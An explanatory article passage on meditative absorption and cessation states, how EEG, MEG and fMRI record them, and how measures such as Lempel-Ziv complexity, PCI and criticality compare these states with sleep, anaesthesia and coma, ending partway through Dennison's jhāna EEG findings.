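# Meditation-induced altered states and what their brain dynamics show about consciousness

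## The meditative states and the ways of recording them

Meditation is a family of practices that train attention, usually by repeatedly bringing it back to the breath, an image or a feeling. Most people who meditate want to be calmer, but after thousands of hours of practice, some can enter states very different from ordinary waking life. They describe absorption so deep that sounds and the body fade from awareness, or awareness with almost nothing in it. Some report having had no experience at all for part of a session.

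Neuroscientists record the brain in meditative states because the people who enter them are healthy, can often start and stop when they choose, and can describe the experience afterwards. Sleep, anaesthesia and coma rarely allow all three. Sometimes a meditator's brain activity resembles that of a seizure or a coma, yet the meditator reports having been wide awake. Such cases bear directly on theories that tie consciousness to a particular pattern of brain activity, provided it is clear what the instrument measured and what state the person was in, which is known mostly from their own account.

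### Concentration and insight practice

Much of the vocabulary comes from Theravada, the Buddhist school of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. Its teachers divide meditation into two systems (Gunaratana, 1988, *The Jhānas*). Concentration practice (*samatha*, also translated as serenity) keeps the mind on a single object until it settles there completely. Insight practice (*vipassanā*) turns attention to sensations, thoughts and moods as they come up, and examines them for impermanence, unsatisfactoriness and the lack of a self. Psychologists use the roughly parallel labels "focused attention" and "open monitoring", but *Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, 2023) cautions that many practices mix the two.

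Insight practice needs some concentration, but Buddhists disagree about how much. Burmese reformers, beginning with Ledi Sayadaw (1846–1923), taught a "dry" insight practice without deep absorption. *Toward a Unified Account of Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation* (Sparby and Sacchet, 2024) reports that this approach shaped much of Western Buddhism, and that teachers brought absorption back to wide audiences only in recent decades. So a very experienced meditator may have little or no experience of absorption.

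### The jhānas

The jhānas are a series of states of absorption that concentration practice can lead to. To reach the first, the meditator keeps attention on an object such as the breath or a coloured disc until five "hindrances" subside: sensual desire, ill will, sluggishness, restlessness and doubt. In many lineages, an inner image, often a light, then appears and becomes the new object of attention.

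Five factors mark the first jhāna. Applied attention puts the mind on the object, and sustained attention keeps it there. The fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa compared these to the striking of a bell and its ringing. *Pīti* is an energized joy felt in the body, while happiness (*sukha*) is quieter. In an old simile, a parched desert traveller feels pīti when he hears of a lake nearby and sukha when he lies in the shade after bathing. In one-pointedness, the whole mind gathers on its object.

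From there, the meditator progresses by letting go of elements of the first jhāna. After mastering it, the meditator starts to find the work of directing attention coarse and disturbing, lets it go, and enters the second. The meditator later lets go of pīti and then happiness in the same way.

| State | What marks it | Change from the state before |
|---|---|---|
| First jhāna | Applied and sustained attention, pīti, happiness, one-pointedness | The hindrances subside |
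| Second jhāna | Pīti, happiness, one-pointedness | Applied and sustained attention drop away |
| Third jhāna | Happiness, one-pointedness | Pīti fades |
| Fourth jhāna | Equanimity, one-pointedness | Neutral feeling replaces happiness |
| Fifth jhāna | Boundless space | Perception of form falls away |
| Sixth jhāna | Boundless consciousness | Consciousness replaces space as the object |
| Seventh jhāna | Nothingness | Absence replaces consciousness as the object |
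| Eighth jhāna | Neither perception nor non-perception | Only a trace of perception remains |

The first four jhānas are called the "form" jhānas and the other four the "formless" ones. The formless jhānas have the same factors as the fourth, but their objects become progressively subtler. In the traditional method Gunaratana describes, the meditator spreads the mental image of a disc as far as it will go, then ignores the disc and attends to the space it covered. Next the meditator attends to the consciousness that pervaded that space, and then to the absence of that consciousness. By the eighth jhāna, perception is so faint that it seems wrong to call it either present or absent.

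The Pali words are safer to use than their English translations, which are inconsistent. *Volitional mental absorption in meditation* (Yang, Sparby and colleagues, 2024), which abbreviates the series to ACAM-J, translates pīti as "joy" in one place and "bliss" in another. *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* (Dennison, 2019) gives "bliss" as a translation of sukha.

*The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, which compares jhāna with speaking in tongues, quotes a practitioner who described quick, subtle movements of thoughts and images during deep concentration and said they disappear when jhāna begins. Dennison's meditators avoided the words "conscious" and "aware" and preferred "presence" or "vivid presence". The jhānas have no fixed length. Traditional mastery includes staying in one for exactly the time decided beforehand. Buddhaghosa likened full absorption to a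 healthy man who can stay on his feet for a day and a night.

How deep the absorption must be is contested, and this matters more for brain research than the translations do, because two laboratories that both write "jhāna" may have recorded rather different states. Sparby and Sacchet compared eight modern manuals and found that they broadly agree on the order of events: attention steadies, energy and joy surge, and contentment and then equanimity follow. The manuals disagree on whether thoughts, sounds, a sense of time or a sense of self can remain. Sparby and Sacchet therefore distinguish three grades. In light jhāna, attention is fairly stable and the body is still present. In the intermediate grade, attention becomes fixed and pīti clearly surges. In deep jhāna, external perception, thinking and the sense of time disappear while awareness stays. Leigh Brasington, who teaches the intermediate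 kind, reached a state without body sensations, sounds or passing time only after almost five months on retreat.

### Brief and extended cessation

Meditators report that awareness persists in every jhāna but not in a cessation (*nirodha*), which they describe as a gap between one moment of experience and a later one. Laukkonen and colleagues put the gap's length at milliseconds or seconds. They define a cessation as "the absence of all experience and consciousness" followed by a strong sense of clarity, openness and vitality. This after-effect helps to distinguish a cessation from a moment of dozing off, which can also leave a gap, but it is not evidence of what happened during the gap.

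Cessations occur in insight practice and do not require the jhānas. A meditator can prepare the conditions for one but cannot produce it at will. In *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction*, Prest and Berryman (2026) reserve "cessation event" for a momentary gap that follows a full passage through either the jhānas or a parallel series of insight stages. Some teachers use the term "fruition" instead, and others call each jhāna a level of cessation because something stops in each.

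Extended cessation (*nirodha samāpatti*, "cessation attainment") is longer and deliberate. Traditionally, it requires mastery of all eight jhānas and one of the two highest stages of awakening. The meditator decides in advance how long to stay, passes through the jhānas, and comes out at roughly the chosen time. Practitioners report no dreams and no sense that time has passed. Buddhaghosa's manual allows up to seven days and warns that a longer stay could harm the body. Tradition also holds that noise and pain cannot rouse meditators unless they resolved beforehand to respond to a particular signal. These claims all come from scripture, commentary and testimony, so researchers have to treat them as hypotheses.

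Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, give a working definition of extended cessation without reference to doctrine. They define it as a state that a person enters voluntarily, with a beginning and an end, no reportable experience, and reproducible psychological after-effects. By their definition, it can last minutes, hours or longer.

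### What EEG, MEG and fMRI measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp, typically tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). A single neuron contributes too little to detect, so the signal comes mainly from large groups of neurons that lie side by side in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and receive input at the same time. EEG tracks changes in brain activity to within milliseconds but locates them poorly, because the skull blurs the voltages. It barely detects activity that is deep in the brain or unsynchronized. Scalp muscles and eye movements also add voltages to the recording.

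Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same currents. The skull hardly distorts these fields, so MEG is usually better at locating a source in the cortex. The fields are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so the machine sits in a shielded room. MEG largely misses currents that point straight towards the scalp, and deep sources are faint here too.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the change in blood oxygen when neurons in a region become more active and fresh blood flows in. It works throughout the brain, including the brainstem, and can be very fine-grained. Yang and colleagues divided the brain of each person in extended cessation into cubes 1.1 millimetres across. But the blood response peaks about five seconds after the neurons become active, and their scanner took 2.9 seconds for each complete image. A rhythm of ten cycles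 per second goes through 29 cycles in that time, so the images can't show it. Breathing and heartbeat also change blood oxygen, and breathing may slow or become shallow in these states, so the team recorded both to correct for them.

Researchers sort EEG and MEG signals by frequency, in cycles per second or hertz (Hz).

| Band | Frequency | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Infraslow | below about 0.5 Hz | over 2 seconds |
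| Delta | 0.5–4 Hz | 2 to 0.25 seconds |
| Theta | 4–8 Hz | 250 to 125 milliseconds |
| Alpha | 8–13 Hz | 125 to 77 milliseconds |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | 77 to 33 milliseconds |
| Gamma | above 30 Hz | under 33 milliseconds |

The band limits are conventions that vary between laboratories; one study of cessation counted everything from 25 to 45 Hz as gamma. The two ends of the range are the hardest to measure. Many EEG set-ups filter out anything slower than about 0.5 Hz, so they would miss a wave that takes eight seconds (0.125 Hz). Dennison used amplifiers that keep such waves and analysed them down to 0.032 Hz, or one cycle in 31 seconds, but such amplifiers also pick up slow voltages from sweat, movement and drifting electrodes. At the gamma end, muscle activity contaminates the recording, because a tense forehead or jaw generates electrical activity at the same frequencies.

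### Four meanings of "energy"

Writers on these states use the word "energy" for four things that have no necessary connection.

Pīti is a feeling traditionally divided into five grades: hairs standing on end, a flash like lightning, waves that run through the body, an uplifting kind, and a joy that fills the whole body. Dennison's lineage counts shaking and jumping into the air among the intense forms. The evidence for pīti comes mostly from people's reports of what they feel.

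The size of an EEG signal can be reported as amplitude or power. Amplitude is the height of a wave in microvolts, and for a smooth wave, average power is half the square of the peak amplitude. A peak of 20 microvolts gives 200 squared microvolts, while a peak of 200 gives 20,000, so ten times the amplitude means a hundred times the power. Squaring also distorts comparisons between bands. Suppose a slow wave of 60 microvolts appears beside an alpha wave of 20 microvolts. The slow wave now has 1,800 of the 2,000 units of power, and alpha's share has fallen from all of the power to a tenth, although its amplitude hasn't changed.

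Scalp amplitude depends heavily on the timing of neural activity, so a large wave does not mean that neurons are more active either. Ten thousand equal sources in perfect synchrony produce ten thousand times the voltage of one, but only about a hundred times as much if their timing is random.

In brain imaging, eigenmode energy is a mathematical weight that combines how strong a spatial pattern of activity is with how finely detailed it is.

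The brain gets its metabolic energy chiefly from glucose and oxygen. EEG and MEG do not measure how much it uses, and the usual fMRI signal reflects the balance between oxygen supply and use, not oxygen use alone. In deep sleep, the brain produces very large EEG waves but uses less fuel than in waking, so EEG amplitude does not indicate metabolic rate.

The four meanings of "energy" are easy to confuse. Dennison treats "high energy states" in the EEG as the counterparts of pīti. This hypothesis about how a feeling relates to a voltage may be right, but the shared word is not evidence for it. A Harvard Gazette quiz, *Your brain on advanced meditation* (Boles, 2026), includes the answer option that in extended cessation "the brain's basic energy patterns drop", which could mean almost any of the four.

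### Pairing reports with recordings

Brain recordings don't come labeled with meditative states such as the third jhāna, and usually only the meditator can supply the labels. Neurophenomenology collects careful first-person reports and uses them to organize the analysis of brain data. Researchers agree on categories with a trained participant, record brain activity, collect ratings as soon as possible, and then analyze the stretches the participant has marked. In one EEG project, described by its researchers in Scientific American's *Advanced Meditation Alters Consciousness and Our Basic Sense of Self*, the meditator graded every cessation immediately after each run.

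Timing is the weak point of these recordings. For extended cessation, Yang and colleagues had participants press a button as they began to incline towards the state and again once they had come out, because nobody can press a button at the moment experience stops. The team discarded the first minute after the entry press and the last minute before the exit press. This makes the remaining data more likely to belong to the state, but it does not show when the state began. Two of the three participants also filled in their questionnaires only after data collection had formally ended. Dennison went over the meditators' practice with them as he reviewed the recording, but he chose not to rely on their views about which jhāna they had reached.

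Cessation poses a deeper problem. If a meditator emerges after fifteen minutes and sincerely reports that there was nothing, experience may have stopped, or it may have continued without the brain storing any memory of it. The report would be the same in both cases. Such memory loss is plausible, since patients under some sedatives talk and follow instructions but later remember none of it, and most people forget most of their dreams. Better interviewing cannot fix this, because no question can retrieve a memory that was never stored. Asking during the state would not help either, because an answer would show that the person was not in cessation, and silence might only mean that they could not or did not care to respond.

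Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on reports given later, as its use of the word "reportable" indicates. Prest and Berryman write that a cessation event is not conscious, yet the meditator knows afterwards that it occurred. If so, the meditator must infer the gap from the break between before and after rather than remember it, much as a viewer notices that a film has skipped. The researchers' own descriptions are also inconsistent. In Scientific American they call cessation a full loss of consciousness and, a little later, a peak experience that suspends ordinary self-awareness and sensory processing, but a person could lose both of those and still be experiencing something.

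Reports of jhāna also depend on memory, but a detailed memory of vivid presence is hard to explain if the meditator experienced nothing. A report of having experienced nothing is weaker evidence, and researchers would need other evidence to strengthen it, such as whether the brain still responded to sounds or could still form memories during the gap.

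## Brain activity in waking, deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma

Recordings from meditators are easier to interpret when compared with recordings from people who are awake, in deep sleep, under anaesthesia or in a coma. The weakness of this comparison is that researchers judge who was conscious in those states from behaviour at the time or a report afterwards. Frohlich, Toker and Monti (2021) concede in *Consciousness Among Delta Waves* that this treats a lack of evidence for consciousness as evidence that a person was unconscious.

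### Typical EEG patterns

Alpha is the most visible EEG rhythm in a healthy adult resting with closed eyes. It is strongest at the back of the head, usually reaches 20 to 50 microvolts and shrinks when the eyes open. EEG power rises as frequency falls, so every recording contains delta power, even without a delta rhythm. Frohlich and colleagues therefore look for a peak above this background. Delta waves in waking people often stay below 15 microvolts.

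Slow waves in the delta band dominate brain activity in deep sleep. Sleep laboratories look for waves of more than 75 microvolts from trough to peak, and many are much larger. *Why have neuroscientists thought that consciousness disappears during dreamless sleep?* reports that people woken from this stage tend to remember nothing or only short, fragmentary thoughts, so deep sleep is not always without experience.

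Propofol, a common surgical anaesthetic, produces similar slow waves. It also shifts alpha activity from the back of the head to the front. *Single-trial classification of awareness state during anesthesia by measuring critical dynamics* contrasts this shift with the less consistent effects of ketamine. Deeper anaesthesia produces burst suppression, in which short bursts of activity interrupt a flat EEG. At still deeper levels, the bursts stop and the EEG stays flat.

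Coma has no single pattern of brain activity. Many patients have delta waves of tens to hundreds of microvolts, while others have burst suppression or even alpha waves. Some survivors later open their eyes but show only reflexes, a condition called the vegetative state or unresponsive wakefulness. Patients in a minimally conscious state respond purposefully, though not every time. In one comparison that Frohlich and colleagues cite, delta power was highest in vegetative patients, lower in minimally conscious patients and lowest in healthy people.

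Generalized epileptic seizures can also produce very large delta waves, often with a sharp spike before each one. In an absence seizure, the person typically goes blank for less than ten seconds and hardly moves.

### Why slow waves interrupt communication

A large slow wave appears on the scalp because many cortical neurons change state at nearly the same time. In the "up state", their membrane voltage is close to the firing threshold and they are active. In the "down state", the voltage moves away from that threshold and they fall silent, often for a few hundred milliseconds. Some papers call this silence an OFF period. Waves below 1 Hz travel across the sleeping cortex at 1.2 to 7 metres per second, generally from front to back.

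Cortical areas communicate when neurons in one area fire, neurons in another respond, and their response affects a third area or returns to the first. This chain breaks if neurons fall silent soon after they become active. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi compares the waking brain to a pluralistic society in which groups vote differently, and the brain in dreamless sleep to a totalitarian one in which everybody raises and lowers their arms together.

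Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, show the effect in one volunteer. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil on the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that makes the cortex beneath it fire. While the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off varied activity across many distant areas. During non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a short, local response. When they raised the strength during sleep from 90 to 160 volts per metre, the response spread widely but was not varied, because many regions stayed active together in a slow wave.

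In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in rats. Propofol and another anaesthetic, sevoflurane, made the brain's response to electrical stimulation far simpler.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how varied a signal is. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (Schartner, Seth and colleagues, 2015) uses a version that starts with the amplitude of each EEG channel over time. Each value becomes 1 if it is above the channel's mean and 0 if it is below. The digits are then joined into one long string, starting with those from all channels at the first moment, then those from all channels at the second, and so on. An algorithm splits this string into "words" and counts them.

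One common rule for splitting works as follows. Start a word at the left and lengthen it for as long as the same run of digits has already occurred earlier in the string, where the earlier run may overlap the current word. The first digit that makes the run new ends the word. Take this string of 16 digits:

0110100011100110 → 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 0111 · 00110

The first word is 0 and the second is 1, since neither has occurred before. The next digit, 1, has occurred, so the third word extends to 10, which is new. The fourth word is 100, because 1 and 10 have both occurred already. The fifth is 0111, because 0, 01 and 011 all occur earlier, at the start of the string. The sixth and last is 00110, because 0, 00, 001 and 0011 have all occurred.

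The string 0101010101010101 also has eight ones, but only three words: 0, 1 and a repetition that runs to the end. Eight zeros followed by eight ones also make three words. A large slow wave produces similarly long blocks of the same digit, so it tends to lower the count.

Longer strings contain more words, so researchers usually divide the word count by the count for the same digits in shuffled order. A result near 0 means the signal is repetitive, and one near 1 means it is about as hard to compress as random digits. Noise therefore scores very high. High Lempel-Ziv complexity shows that a signal is varied, but the variation may be disorganized, and some of it may come from muscles. Laboratories also use different versions of the algorithm, which makes their raw counts hard to compare.

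Schartner and colleagues found that this measure falls under propofol.

### The perturbational complexity index

Casali and colleagues dealt with the noise problem by measuring only the brain's response to a known disturbance. They deliver a TMS pulse many times, record the first 300 milliseconds after each with 60 electrodes, and average the recordings so that most unrelated activity cancels out. A model then estimates where in the cortex the response arose. A statistical test assigns a 1 to each place and moment with significant activity and a 0 to the rest. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of this grid after normalization:

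PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H(p))

Here c is the number of words, L is the number of digits in the grid and p is the share of ones. The entropy, H(p), equals −p log₂p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). It is 1 when ones and zeros are equally common and falls as either becomes rare. Dividing by H(p) corrects for the share of ones, because a grid with very few ones is easy to compress however they are arranged.

PCI is high only when the response is both widespread and varied. A response that stays local gives a low value because most of the grid is empty. A response that spreads everywhere in the same form also gives a low value, because the grid is repetitive.

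The original study covered 208 sessions in 52 people. PCI ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 in 32 healthy people who were awake, and from 0.12 to 0.31 in people who were asleep or anaesthetised and showed no signs of consciousness. Six people under lighter propofol sedation, who responded only to loud calling or prodding, scored between 0.34 and 0.42. One person scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

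The main validation of PCI came three years later, in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016). The team began by testing PCI in 150 healthy people and communicative brain-injured patients, who could say whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions, including dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, from the unconscious ones without error, but this is less impressive because the cutoff was derived from the same data. The team then applied the cutoff to 81 patients with disorders of consciousness. PCI exceeded 0.31 in 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%).

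Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with the cutoff already fixed at 0.31. The analysts did not know the patients' diagnoses. Of 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 scored above the cutoff. The team could stimulate only one site in half of its patients, which may have lowered some scores.

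Results from vegetative patients are harder to interpret. In the 2016 study, 13 had no measurable response, 21 had a low PCI and 9 had a high one. In Moscow, 7 had a low PCI and 4 had a high one. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that patients with high scores may keep a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not express. This is plausible, but the patients cannot confirm it. Six-month outcomes were available for three of the four high-scoring patients in Moscow. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. PCI is strong evidence about consciousness in people whose brains resemble those in the benchmark, but weaker evidence in others.

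The equipment and analysis are demanding too. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes a faster version of the method that needs fewer electrodes and has a sensitivity of 91.9%.

### Criticality

Criticality is the boundary between two regimes of a system's dynamics. In the brain, the branching ratio, *m*, is the average number of further bursts of activity that each burst triggers a moment later. If *m* is 0.8, one burst has on average about 0.1 descendants after ten steps, and the activity dies out. If *m* is 1.2, it has about six, and the activity keeps growing. At the critical value of exactly 1, cascades of activity, called avalanches, of every size and duration can occur.

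In *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness*, Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024) argue that criticality could explain PCI. A pulse should fade quickly in a subcritical brain and spread uniformly in a supercritical one, so the response would be simple in either case.

Researchers can also look for long-range temporal correlations. Near a critical point, fluctuations fade slowly, so the strength of a rhythm now is related to its strength many seconds later. To measure this, analysts track the rhythm's amplitude, subtract the mean and keep a running total of what is left. They cut that total into windows, remove the straight-line trend from each, measure the remaining fluctuation and repeat with longer windows. The fluctuation grows roughly as the window length raised to a power, the Hurst exponent. An exponent of 0.5 means the signal has no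 long-range correlations, and making the window 100 times longer increases the fluctuation 10 times. With an exponent of 0.75, the same change increases it about 32 times.

Measures of chaoticity place brain activity relative to a different boundary, the "edge of chaos". In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially, so a small initial distance d₀ becomes about d₀e^(λt) after time t. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is positive in chaos, negative when nearby states converge, and zero at the edge of chaos. Nobody can restart a brain from almost the same state, so analysts find moments when the recorded signal was similar and measure how quickly it diverged. They also use the 0–1 chaos test, which gives low scores to regular signals and high scores to chaotic ones.

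These estimates are indirect. Avalanche sizes in a critical system follow a power law, meaning that each doubling in size makes avalanches rarer by the same factor. However, *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* notes that similar power laws can appear without criticality.

### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

Propofol, xenon and ketamine are useful to compare because all three can leave a person unresponsive, but people under ketamine often dream. Maschke and colleagues analyzed EEG that another team had recorded from 15 healthy adults, five for each drug, before and during surgical-level anaesthesia. Afterwards, nobody given propofol or xenon reported any experience, while the ketamine group described vivid dreams.

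Propofol and xenon enlarged the EEG waves but reduced the number of avalanches. They also lowered the branching ratio, which points to subcritical dynamics. Ketamine shortened the avalanches but did not significantly change their number or the branching ratio. An earlier version of the study, *Criticality of resting-state EEG predicts perturbational complexity and level of consciousness* (Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2023), reports that Lempel-Ziv complexity fell and the largest Lyapunov exponent rose under propofol and xenon but not under ketamine.

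Moving further from criticality therefore meant that activity died out sooner and the signal became more chaotic. The waking brain was already slightly on the chaotic side of the critical point, and propofol and xenon moved it further into chaos. Both drugs raised the score on the 0–1 test for chaos only when the team filtered the signal with a 4 Hz cutoff. Long-range correlations distinguished the groups less well. Propofol strengthened them in the delta band, and xenon weakened them in the alpha band.

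The same team predicted each person's PCI from resting EEG, using a model trained on the other 14 people. The model's predictions were off by 0.067 on average, and a cutoff of 0.35 separated everyone who reported experience from everyone who did not.

In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) used a computer model of 84 connected brain regions. Activity was sparse or random when the connections were weak, and settled into a fixed pattern when they were strong. At intermediate strengths, a simulated pulse increased complexity up to fivefold. At about the same setting, the model's spontaneous activity was also most "fluid", meaning that the pattern of correlations between regions changed most over time.

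Breyton and colleagues then found that fluidity measured in EEG perfectly separated propofol and xenon from waking and ketamine. Lempel-Ziv complexity separated them less well. It was clearly lower than in waking in all five people under propofol but in only three of the five under xenon. Under ketamine, it was lower in two people, higher in two and much the same in one. The number of distinct avalanche patterns fell in every person under every drug, including those who were dreaming. This number seems to track anaesthesia, or perhaps contact with the outside world, more closely than experience.

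These recordings come from the same 15 people whom Maschke and colleagues studied, so the agreement between the two papers is not an independent replication. Five people per drug are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of ketamine. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* (Varley, Sporns and colleagues, 2020) provides some support from other recordings. In data recorded directly from a macaque's cortex, activity stayed closer to waking under ketamine than under propofol.

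### Resting measures after brain injury

Measures that work in healthy people under anaesthesia may fail in patients with brain injuries, because the injury itself changes the EEG. Maschke, Belloli and colleagues (2024), in *The role of etiology in the identification of clinical markers of consciousness*, analyzed resting EEG from 260 patients, of whom 129 were in the vegetative state and 101 in the minimally conscious state. Across the whole group, patients with stronger alpha activity tended to have a higher diagnosed level of consciousness. When the team grouped patients by cause of injury, this relationship was clear only in those whose brains had lacked oxygen. These patients had weaker EEGs and worse diagnoses than the others, which produced much of the overall correlation.

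In patients with head injuries or strokes, Lempel-Ziv complexity correlated only moderately with diagnosis (0.34). It correlated much more strongly (0.93) with the slope of the power spectrum, which describes how steeply power falls as frequency rises. After correction for the slope, the relationship with diagnosis was no longer significant. Much of the apparent loss of complexity may therefore be a shift towards slow activity. None of the measures worked in patients with other conditions, such as encephalitis or poisoning.

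There is less evidence on criticality. The 2023 version of the anaesthesia study cites earlier work in which the brain activity of patients with disorders of consciousness was far from the edge of chaos and moved closer as they recovered, but its own results come only from healthy volunteers.

### Exceptions without meditation

Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, have very large delta waves while awake. Frohlich and colleagues report that the power of these waves at 2.8 Hz is more than ten times that in other children. Children with the syndrome have intellectual disabilities and little speech, but they imitate people, use gestures and clearly act on purpose. In *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity*, Frohlich, Bird and colleagues (2020) found that the complexity of these children's EEG still differs between waking and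 sleep, although both states have large delta waves.

Slow brain activity has accompanied consciousness or responsiveness in other cases. One girl had discharges at 2.5 to 3.5 Hz from the age of eight and throughout nine years of follow-up, with no disturbance of consciousness. In a study of 90 patients given propofol, three squeezed a hand on command while their frontal delta waves were strong. The psychedelic drug DMT can increase slow activity during intense experiences. *Paradoxical pharmacological dissociations result from drugs that enhance delta oscillations* points out that slow waves are not a universal sign of unconsciousness, since a drug can produce them in an awake person.

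One explanation is that neurons may be falling silent in only part of the cortex. Electrodes inside the skulls of 13 neurosurgical patients showed that these OFF periods are often local even in deep sleep. In sleep-deprived rats, small patches of cortex fall silent while the animals are awake. A scalp electrode could pick up large waves from such patches while the rest of the cortex works normally. This explanation fits some cases better than it fits Angelman syndrome, where the waves are widespread.

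The location of delta waves may also matter. One sleep study linked delta power at the back of the cortex to the absence of dreaming, but a later blinded replication attempt failed. A man with delirium after surgery had delta waves at the back of the head while he was awake.

Most of the people in these examples were ill, drugged or cognitively impaired. This is partly why the very slow, large waves that Dennison reports in healthy meditators are interesting.

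In alpha coma, the reverse case, the patient cannot be woken, yet the EEG contains a rhythm at the frequency of relaxed waking. Frequency alone does not distinguish this rhythm from normal alpha, but it usually spreads more widely over the head and does not change when someone opens the patient's eyes or makes a noise.

The table compares these states; a dash means that the studies described here give no clear figure.

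| State | Typical EEG | Evidence of experience | Lempel-Ziv complexity | PCI | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking rest | Alpha, small delta | Clear | High | 0.44–0.67 | Near critical |
| Deep sleep | Large slow waves | Little or none | Low | 0.18–0.28 | — |
| REM sleep | Mostly small, mixed waves | Frequent dreams | — | 0.46 in one sleeper | — |
| Propofol | Large slow waves, frontal alpha | None reported | Low | 0.13–0.30 | Subcritical, more chaotic |
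| Xenon | Large slow waves | None reported | Usually low | 0.12–0.31 | Subcritical, more chaotic |
| Ketamine | No consistent slowing | Vivid dreams | Mixed | Above 0.31 | Close to waking |
| Coma | Delta, burst suppression or alpha | No signs | — | — | — |
| Vegetative state | Often large delta | No signs | Depends on injury | Mostly 0.31 or below | — |
| Minimally conscious state | Less delta | Intermittent signs | Depends on injury | Mostly above 0.31 | — |
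| Angelman syndrome, awake | Very large delta | Clear | Differs from sleep | — | — |

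## Very large slow waves and seizure-like activity in jhāna meditators

Dennison reports very large, very slow waves in meditators who were healthy, unlike children with Angelman syndrome, and who described themselves as more alert than usual. If the waves come from the brain, they are a new challenge for theories that treat large slow waves as a mark of unconsciousness. If they come from the skin or from breathing movements, they have no bearing on consciousness. Researchers have disagreed about the source since 2019, and the published recordings are not enough to settle it.

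### How Dennison made the recordings

Paul Dennison is an independent researcher in London. According to Buddhistdoor Global's *Book Review* of his later book, he went from physics to a Thai monastery and then to psychotherapy, and helped establish the Samatha Trust. This British charity teaches a form of concentration practice that a former Thai-Cambodian monk introduced in the 1960s. Its meditators control their breathing, using two lengths of breath that are longer than normal and two that are shorter, partly to keep the practice separate from everyday life.

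Dennison recruited 29 of the roughly 400 people who practise this method in Britain, Ireland and the United States. They had from 4 to more than 40 years of experience, and most meditated for 30 to 60 minutes a day. All knew concentration practice well, but their experience of jhāna varied, and none would have claimed complete mastery of it.

Dennison recorded the meditators between 2014 and 2018, mostly on ten-day retreats. They sat on the floor with their backs unsupported, wearing caps with 21 or 31 electrodes. They rested for a few minutes, first with eyes closed and then with eyes open, before trying to progress through the jhānas. Each session took 35 to 40 minutes, which was faster than some of them were used to. He excluded two people because of poor electrode contact. The other 27 produced 35 recordings, because he recorded six of them two or three times.

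Dennison then looked through the traces for unusual features and rated the strength of each by eye. He is the paper's only author and does not mention a second rater who did not know whose recording it was. The study had no control group, but he writes that existing EEG studies of meditation and consciousness served as one.

Three features stood out.

| Feature | People (recordings) | In meditation | Dennison's comparison |
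|---|---|---|---|
| Infraslow waves | 21 (26) | About 0.125 Hz; mean 417 microvolts in the five strongest cases | Deep sleep: 1 Hz, 200 microvolts |
| Spindles | 25 (31) | Mostly 7.5–10.5 Hz | Light sleep: 9–16 Hz |
| Spike-waves | 8 (11) | 3.4–7.8 Hz, at the back of the head | Absence epilepsy: 3–4 Hz, often frontal |

### Infraslow waves

In the strongest cases, long trains of smooth, regular waves dominated the EEG. Dennison measured more than 600 of these waves in eight recordings from five people. They lasted 8.36 seconds on average and had a mean peak-to-trough height of 417 microvolts, with a range of under 100 to 2,255. A sixth person had isolated waves of up to 2,400 microvolts, strongest at the forehead and temples. Dennison suspects that these have a different cause and left them out of the averages.

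For deep sleep, Dennison uses published values of about 1 Hz and 200 microvolts, give or take 100. (The paper prints millivolts, "mV", which must be a typo.) The average meditation wave was therefore about twice as high as a sleep slow wave and lasted about eight times as long. He adds that the meditation waves are slower and higher than those of high-voltage delta coma.

He calls the differences from sleep statistically significant at p < 0.1, a threshold at which one test in ten gives a "significant" result when there is no real difference. Most researchers use 0.05, which halves that risk. The lenient threshold hardly matters for the frequencies, since 0.125 Hz and 1 Hz are so far apart. A bigger problem is that the sleep values come from other laboratories, whose equipment may have filtered out eight-second waves.

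The waves also seemed to travel. In one meditator, they took about 0.6 seconds to move from the front of the head to the back, a speed of roughly half a metre per second. That is slower than the slow waves of sleep, although the time varied widely from wave to wave.

Dennison used software to estimate, from the scalp voltages, where in the cortex the waves arose. It placed 44% of the activity under the crown of the head, 24% at the front, 20% at the back and 12% at the sides. In the meditator with the clearest travelling waves, the crown's share was 93% in 2014 and 99.7% in 2017, after more practice of jhāna. A second person's waves also became more concentrated at the crown between two recordings. However, the software treats every voltage as coming from the brain, so it would attribute even a voltage produced by the skin to somewhere in the cortex.

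### The power of the waves

*The Neuroscience of Jhāna*, the Samatha Trust's summary for meditators, compares the waves with a typical resting EEG of 20 to 30 microvolts and estimates that their power is about 10,000 times as high. Power varies with the square of the amplitude, so the estimate depends heavily on which wave is used.

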